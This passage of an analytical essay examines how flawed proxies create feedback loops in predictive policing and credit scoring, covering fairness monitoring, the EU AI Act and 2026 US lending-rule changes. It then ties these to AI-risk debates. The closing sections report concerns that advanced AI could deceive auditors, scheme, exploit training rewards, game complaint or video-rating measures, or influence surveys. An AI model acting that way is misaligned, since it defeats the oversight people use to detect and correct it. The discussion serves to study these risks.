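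The monitor could test Upstart's model on applicant data, which outsiders usually cannot do. Lenders generally do not record race for personal loans, so the monitor estimated each applicant's race from their name and address. It compared approval rates and prices between groups and found that Black applicants were approved less often, by a margin large enough to matter in practice. It then searched for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that would serve the lender's purpose about as well while narrowing the gap.

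Upstart and the monitor never agreed on what "about as well" meant. Upstart objected to giving up accuracy. The monitor argued that a small loss of accuracy could fall within the uncertainty of the model's performance, in which case the lender could not be confident that the alternative was worse. The final report recorded an impasse, and Upstart did not have to adopt the alternative.

An example shows why both positions are reasonable. Suppose that in a test of 10,000 loans, 10.0 percent would default under the current model and 10.3 percent under the alternative. The margin of error on each figure is about 0.6 percentage points, so the test cannot show that the alternative is worse. If the difference is real, though, the alternative would lead to 3,000 more defaults per million loans. Testing more loans could show whether the difference is real, but it would not determine how much a lender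 should give up to narrow a gap between groups.

Selective labels also make the comparison harder. Suppose both models would approve the same 800 applicants, and each would also approve 100 people whom the other would refuse. If the current model made the decisions, the lender knows how its extra 100 repaid but has no outcomes for the alternative's. The alternative's 100 might have been better borrowers, but a test on past loans could not show this. The monitor was looking for discrimination rather than feedback, but the missing outcomes limit both inquiries. Approving a random sample of applicants, or obtaining repayment records from other lenders, would have helped settle the argument about accuracy.

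### The European Union's AI Act

Upstart volunteered for outside monitoring. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes some checks compulsory, mostly for credit scoring and for police tools that assess individuals.

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or from an assessment of their personality. Police may still use a system to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A score like Chicago's, calculated from arrest histories, would probably fall under the ban if police relied on it alone. If it were one factor among several, it would count as high-risk and carry additional duties.

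PredPol would largely fall outside both provisions. The European Commission said in guidelines from February 2025 that the ban generally does not cover forecasts about places, and the Act's list of high-risk police uses does not mention them. The Act therefore does little to help anyone detect the patrol loop. A force could replace a banned list of people with a map of the streets where they live, although the map might count as profiling under the guidelines if police used it to score individuals.

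The EU AI Act lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, except when it is used to detect fraud. The duties for high-risk systems like these were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments move the date to 2 December 2027. Providers will have to examine their training data for bias, document how the system works and ensure that it logs events automatically.

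If a high-risk system keeps learning after its release, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must address any remaining "feedback loops". This is the most direct legal provision on feedback, but its scope is uncertain. Many lenders use a fixed model and replace it every year or so with one trained on newer loans. The fixed model does not learn while in use, but its refusals still affect which loans the next model is trained on. A separate duty to check training data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs, may cover this case better.

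The Act should make loops easier to detect, though mainly for regulators. Providers of credit models assess their own compliance, without an outside examiner. Supervisors can demand documents and data, but academic researchers and campaign groups have no general right to them. Lenders must keep logs for at least six months or, if they are banks, for as long as financial rules require. Six months is too short for an auditor who wants to know whether refused applicants defaulted on loans from other lenders within two years. The Act also does not require lenders to obtain those outcomes.

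### What changed in American lending law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans American lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. From 1977 Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognised an "effects test", also known as disparate impact. Under this test, a lending practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. That last condition is the legal basis for searching for less discriminatory alternatives, as Upstart's monitor did.

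The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and effective 21 July, removed the effects test. A lender can now break the regulation only by treating people differently on purpose, which includes deliberately using a neutral-looking criterion as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic.

The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the Act, which does not mention disparate impact and, the agency says, lacks the language about effects that led the Supreme Court to allow such claims under other laws. The Court has never ruled on whether this Act allows them. The regulators who introduced the test in 1977 relied on congressional committee reports, not on the statute itself. The agency also cites the president's April 2025 order to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

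Challengers reply that Congress intended the test. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* notes that a 1976 Senate report told courts they could look at the effects of a lender's practices. Congress later amended the Act several times without rejecting the test, and federal agencies under administrations of both parties accepted it. This history is the challengers' best answer to the CFPB's best argument, the statute's wording. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether they will agree with the CFPB.

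The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Such claims still cover mortgages because the Supreme Court allowed them for housing in 2015, and some states, including New York, apply a similar test to other loans.

The effect on detecting loops is indirect. A disparate-impact test compares groups, so it would miss a lender that wrongly refused thin-file applicants of every race at the same rate. But the threat of liability gave lenders a reason to examine refusals, test other models and hire outside analysts. Two companies in this business, BLDS and SolasAI, are plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in Washington in May 2026 against the revised ECOA rule, along with the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private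 companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes BLDS as a provider of statistical analysis and SolasAI as a software developer. The plaintiffs' lawyers include Relman Colfax, Upstart's former monitor. The plaintiffs also object to the rule-making process, including a comment period of only 32 days.

The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban used to cover a lender's "acts or practices", such as whom it targeted with advertising, but now covers only statements, including images. If lenders avoid a neighbourhood and its residents stop applying, the lenders' files will contain no loans or refusals from there for an auditor to study.

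### Fewer loans to people lenders usually refuse

The third change affects missing outcomes most directly. Special purpose credit programmes let lenders serve a disadvantaged group on terms that would otherwise count as discrimination. Under the old rule, a for-profit lender could set one up for people who probably would not get credit under its usual standards, or would get it on worse terms. Those loans could provide data on how some people refused by a scorecard would repay, but those borrowers are not a random sample because the lender still chooses among applicants.

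For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for such a programme. If they use another protected characteristic, such as age, they need evidence that each borrower would not get credit without the programme because of that characteristic. Few lenders could produce this evidence, because a lender does not know how others would treat the applicants it refuses. Programmes run by non-profit organisations face no new conditions.

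The CFPB says its changes clarify the law, and cites a presidential order against "illegal preferences". It also quotes the 1976 law's congressional negotiators, who wanted exemptions for borrowers who would otherwise "effectively be denied credit". The National Consumer Law Center responds that Congress expressly authorised these programmes, and that the new conditions make them nearly impossible to run.

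Federal agencies have also withdrawn their earlier encouragement. In June 2026 the CFPB rescinded an advisory opinion on how for-profit lenders should plan such programmes. *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings* (Lee, 2026) reports that the bureau said it was removing language that might cause confusion once the new rule applied. In August seven agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged lenders to offer the programmes, according to *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026).

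On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. They challenge all three changes, which end the effects test, narrow the ban on discouragement and limit special purpose programmes. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) presents their argument that discrimination persists, sometimes in disguised forms in AI-based lending, and that the old rules helped to reduce it. The National Consumer Law Center, which published this account, and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs.

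Even if the rule survives, a lender can approve at random some applicants it would otherwise refuse, without considering anyone's race or sex. It would learn more about its mistakes this way than from a programme for one group. But it would no longer have official encouragement to lend to people it usually refuses, and it would face less legal pressure to find out whether it was wrong about them.

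### The records that remain

Outsiders will also see less of small-business lending. A companion rule narrows the data that lenders must collect on business loan applications. The CFPB says this will simplify the process and improve data quality, according to KPMG (2026). The fuller data would not have shown whether refused businesses could repay, but they would have helped researchers see where refusals were concentrated.

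The new rule on discrimination does not change lenders' duties to give reasons for a refusal and, generally, to keep consumer applications for 25 months after telling the applicant their decision. That is just long enough for an auditor who also has credit bureau files to repeat the two-year check that Blattner and Nelson made for mortgage applicants, but Regulation B does not require lenders to commission such a check.

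## What the two cases say about correcting a flawed measure

Recorded crime and recorded repayment are both proxies, and researchers in both fields have shown how they can mislead the organisations that rely on them. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence expect that people will usually notice when a system is optimising for the wrong measure and fix it as they go. Others expect that people will usually fix only the failures they can measure.

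The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes the second argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He pairs easily measured goals with the ones people actually want, as in "Reducing reported crimes, vs. actually preventing crime". Trial and error works for easily measured goals because anyone can see which attempts improved the score. For the other goals, people have to understand why an action should work. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well the two kinds of goal can be pursued, because it can try far more strategies than people could. He thinks people will improve bad proxies for a while, until the systems become too complex for them to follow.

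Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, took an optimistic view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He estimated a very roughly 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry most about the long-term future. His main reason was that AI would develop gradually, so researchers could correct systems already in use. He also expected them to fix safety problems properly instead of working around them. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) shortens this to a 90 percent chance that AI systems will be safe. That is a broader claim, because a flawed measure can do lasting harm without threatening extinction.

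### Two ways to lower a number

Suppose a town has 100 burglaries a month and victims report 60 of them. The police chief wants the reported figure to fall by a fifth, to 48. Officers could reach that target by preventing 20 burglaries, if victims still reported 60 percent of the remaining 80, or by preventing none and talking 12 victims out of filing a report. The chief would need a survey of residents to tell whether the town had 80 burglaries or 100.

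Something similar reportedly happened under CompStat, which US police departments use to track crime and police activity, and whose results affect officers' pay and promotion. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) reports that New York's records showed crime down 80 percent, while interviews with officers suggested a fall of about 40 percent. If both figures were right, police were recording only a third of the crimes they would once have recorded. Clarke took the figures from a podcast, so they are weak evidence of the scale of underrecording.

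Laurel Eckhouse developed a more systematic test for manipulated crime statistics. Police can reclassify a reported rape as "unfounded", meaning they concluded that no crime occurred, but they cannot do this with other violent crimes. Researchers can use this difference to look for tampering when they can see only the altered figures. Eckhouse's model also shows that the measure can lead even officials who care about the public interest to concentrate on work that does not serve it.

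A lender can improve its figures in the same way. Suppose 900 of its borrowers have a 4 percent chance of default and another 100 have a 15 percent chance. If it refuses the 100, its default rate falls from 5.1 to 4 percent. But 85 of the people refused would have repaid, and if a repaid loan earns 20 and a default costs 80, those 100 loans would have earned 500 in total.

PredPol fits Christiano's argument less exactly, because the argument concerns systems that search for whatever action scores best. PredPol's formula only forecasts records and does not choose patrols to raise or lower a total. The similarity comes later, when people have to discover that a measure is wrong even though it still seems to work.

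### Who loses when the measure is wrong

Shah also expects AI developers to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. Police forces and lenders have no such incentive, because most of the harm from their mistakes falls on other people. A lender that wrongly stops lending to a group loses a small profit on each loan it does not make, while the applicants get neither the money nor a chance to raise their credit scores. Slow correction in policing and lending is therefore weaker evidence against Shah's argument than it first seems, at least for dangers that developers share.

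Another reason for optimism is that a measure does not have to be perfect. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that small differences between an AI system's goals and human values may be harmless, so the question is how close the two need to be. In the urn model of Oakland, a district that should get 57 percent of patrols ends up with all of them if only discoveries count, but with 60 percent if accurate reports have equal weight. Officers discover crime equally well in both cases, but the first error is disastrous and the second might be tolerable.

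Grace also expects the gap to shrink as AI systems learn from more data, and points to how well they have learned what human faces look like. But more data reduces the error only if the missing cases eventually have a chance to appear in it. A photograph of a face stays in the training data even if a model failed to expect it, whereas a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. In the Bogotá simulation, too, more crime reports with the same gaps would not have helped.

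### Changing the world to fit the record

An organisation can also make a simplified record more accurate by changing the world to match it. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James C. Scott describes how governments made societies "legible", or easy to record and control from the centre. Early states knew little about their subjects' wealth, land or identity. To tax and conscript people, officials replaced local customs for names, measurements and land with standard categories. A map of taxable landowners helped to create the system of ownership it showed, because the law enforced the map's categories.

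Scott's model for this process is forestry. Officials in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony came to see a tree as a volume of timber or firewood. They ignored the leaves that fed cattle, the bark used in medicine and tanning, and the people who grazed animals or gathered food among the trees. Foresters then managed the forest itself according to this narrow view. Scott thinks large companies simplify the world as much as governments do, except that a company's simplifications have to be profitable.

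Maps of arrests and other police records fit the first half of this account, because they reduce a neighbourhood to dated incidents in squares and leave out whatever nobody reported or discovered. They fit the second half less well. In Jabri's study, patrols seem to have reduced serious crime in the squares on the map, which made those places less like the forecast. Patrols can still make the records look more like the forecast, because officers add the offences they discover. Arrests also have lasting effects on people. In Chicago, an arrest could count towards a person's risk score even if a court had dismissed the case.

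People change how they handle money to appear in credit files. The credit-builder loan in the St. Louis trial, which returned $50 of each monthly payment, cost $48 and never let the borrower use anyone else's money. Someone who put $50 a month into a savings account would have shown much the same discipline and kept the $48, but those deposits would not have appeared in a credit file.

The resulting record does show whether someone can make a fixed payment every month. But producing it can damage the finances it is supposed to describe, as it did for people in the trial who fell behind on their existing loans. Becoming an authorised user on a relative's card creates the opposite problem, because the file then shows years of payments that someone else made.

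However, few people reshape their finances this much. Most Americans start their credit record with an ordinary card or loan, and very few start with a secured card. Scott's account explains the pressure on someone with a thin file better than how most people get a score.

### What local knowledge was worth

Scott argues that formal schemes fail when they shut out practical knowledge, which people gain from experience of a place or a job. The evidence from policing and lending is mixed. The crime analyst in Kent spent hours each day studying local offenders and the places they went, yet the algorithm's boxes captured more of the recorded crime than the analyst's. In South Africa, branch staff turned down applicants whose loans later made money. Oakland supports Scott better, because its assistant police chief rejected PredPol based on how residents already regarded the force, something he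 could not have learned from crime records.

Scott notes that simplification also makes public health measures and welfare possible, and he doesn't claim that it always ends badly. In his account, the worst disasters also required an extreme faith in planning, a state willing to force its plans on people, and a society too weak to resist. American cities using PredPol had journalists, campaigners and elected councils, and Santa Cruz's council banned the technology. An applicant with no credit file has much less power over a lender, but can at least try another one.

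### How people found the faults

The pessimists' best evidence is that the faulty data appeared to confirm the model. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulation, bad loans looked far rarer in the lender's own records than they were, so a manager who checked those records regularly would have had no reason to change the model.

The people the systems served worst were also the hardest to find in the data. Credit files could not show whether refused applicants with no other accounts would have repaid, and Chicago's list left out people who had been shot but never arrested. Even the official count of Americans without credit records was nearly twice the corrected figure, and the error went uncorrected for ten years.

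Police oversight did not fill these gaps. *Policing's Information Problem*, a law review article, argues that officials defer to the police because they trust them or fear the police lobby, and that the police have a culture of keeping information from outsiders. As a result, neither officials nor the police know whether policing is keeping people safe. Victim surveys can measure crime independently of the police, but they need funding.

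Optimists can reply that small groups of outsiders found the fault anyway. Harcourt described the ratchet effect in 2007, four years before the Los Angeles trial began. Lum and Isaac published their simulation in 2016, and Ensign and colleagues had a partial remedy a year later. But Lum and Isaac could run PredPol's algorithm only because its designers had published it, as HRDAG acknowledges. Outsiders also needed luck, because the largest set of real forecasts reached journalists through an unsecured server.

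Oakland's 2015 decision also counts against the strongest form of the pessimistic view. Police officials there rejected the software without measuring a feedback loop, because thinking about how officers would use the map was enough to persuade them. Christiano thinks hard-to-measure goals require this kind of understanding, and he worries that it will lose influence as reasoning by trial and error becomes more powerful.

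### Corrected or only abandoned

To correct a patrol system, a department would keep the forecasts and repair the measure, for example by logging patrol visits and dividing the number of crimes discovered by the number of visits. Cities' published reasons for dropping or refusing PredPol mention no attempt to do this. The departments kept their crime records, and many could go on using them in ordinary hot-spot maps. Dropping the software therefore ends one use of a flawed measure but doesn't improve it.

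Clarke had expected that even abandoning an algorithm would be difficult. In his example, a police chief who realises that an algorithm is biased keeps using it, because giving it up would probably raise reported crime and hurt the chief's career. But Los Angeles had stopped using PredPol five months before he wrote. In a comment on the essay, Shah was not sure that people would prefer more crime, higher costs and only human bias to less crime, lower costs and a biased algorithm. Clarke accepted the point, but added that using an algorithm now could make it harder to remove later.

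The Los Angeles trial suggests that the choice mattered less than either of them assumed. It found no clear difference between the algorithm's maps and the analysts' maps in crime or the racial mix of arrests, so giving up the algorithm would have changed little for a chief or for residents.

Credit scores are harder to give up because they work much better. They are less accurate for minority mortgage applicants than for others, but far better than guessing for both groups, so a lender that dropped them because of the gap would lose useful information about all applicants. The table covers four of the five mechanisms that Clarke thinks could keep a bad proxy in place. The fifth, lobbying by people who profit from the system, is hard to judge from the evidence in either field.

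| What keeps a bad proxy in place | PredPol | Credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Weak: the maps brought little measurable gain | Strong: a lender bears the cost of trial loans, while rivals can learn from them |
| Real doubt about the harm | Strong: a quiet box may mean deterrence or no crime | Strong: refused applicants leave no outcome |
| Dependence on the system | Weak: police could return to older maps | Strong: lenders are much less willing to lend without a score |
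| Resistance by the system itself | None | None |

An AI system that does much of an economy's work would be more like credit scoring than PredPol. Clarke compares such dependence to our dependence on electricity, which people would be unlikely to give up even if research showed that it would make the future worse. The withdrawals from PredPol are therefore weak evidence that people would abandon a flawed but very useful AI system.

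In a later interview, Shah distinguished between finding solutions and putting them into practice. According to Wiblin's summary, he expects safety research largely to keep up with AI capabilities, even if AI begins to speed up its own development, but does not expect governance to do so. Policing followed a similar pattern on a small scale. Researchers proposed a filter for discovered incidents in 2017, but cities were still deciding whether to keep the software in 2020.

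### How advanced AI differs

Neither PredPol's formula nor a credit score is built to deceive, so an auditor who reruns either on old data gets the same answer whether or not its owner knows about the audit. This may not hold for advanced AI. In an interview with Shah, 80,000 Hours raised the concern that current models already lie, scheme and exploit flaws in how their training rewards them. Shah agreed that developers could easily train a model to be deceptive by accident, and that this might even be likely, but he was not persuaded by the arguments that catastrophe is probable.

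It may also be harder to keep measures independent. PredPol has no influence over what residents tell a survey interviewer. Clarke imagines an AI police service that tries to minimise complaints and so better protects people who do not complain. A survey could expose this, unless the system also had a reason to influence the answers. In replies to readers of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes an AI system trained to produce outcomes that people would rate as acceptable on video. He expects the videos to still look fine after things have gone badly wrong, because the problem would lie in facts too complicated for people to understand.

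By Jabri's estimates, even a patrol loop that fed itself would be slow, which leaves plenty of time to intervene but also makes the loop hard to see. Clarke similarly argues that the first warning sign from AI may come too late if change is too fast, and that people may miss or ignore it if change is too slow.

A technology can take longer to spread than to invent, so the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) analyses how quickly people adopt AI before how quickly developers improve it. Police in Plainfield apparently ignored nearly all of PredPol's forecasts, which limited any harm the forecasts could do. An AI system that carried out its own decisions would not have this safeguard. Cities could also stop using PredPol by ending a contract, but a system that other services depended on would be much harder to switch off.

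PredPol's flaw was easy to find because anyone who reads its simple formula can see that it has no term for patrols. Nobody can check a large neural network this way. But a simple formula also cannot detect that patrols create records, while a more capable system with access to patrol logs might infer this. *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* raises a related objection to Christiano, that systems with a detailed understanding of the world would not have to rely on trial and error. Developers could train them to reason well on tasks with quick feedback, and the systems could then apply that skill to tasks with slower feedback.

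Understanding helps only if the system's goal is right. If a lender rewards an AI system for a low default rate, a better understanding of lending will also make the system better at finding people to refuse. It could correctly predict that 85 of the 100 doubtful applicants would repay and still turn down all 100.

Capable AI might also help to correct other AI, which a credit score cannot do. In the same discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo earlier damage, such as the manipulation caused by maximising clicks on social media. If they had already lost the power to reverse such damage, he expected them to lose nearly all control over the future. Christiano also thought at the time that people would more likely than not solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

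Lending and policing involve questions with definite answers. A lender can find out whether a doubtful applicant will repay by making the loan, and researchers can survey residents about whether their homes have been burgled. One of Christiano's examples is much harder to check. A campaign can measure whether it persuaded Bob to vote for Alice, but no later record would show whether an AI adviser had helped Bob decide well.
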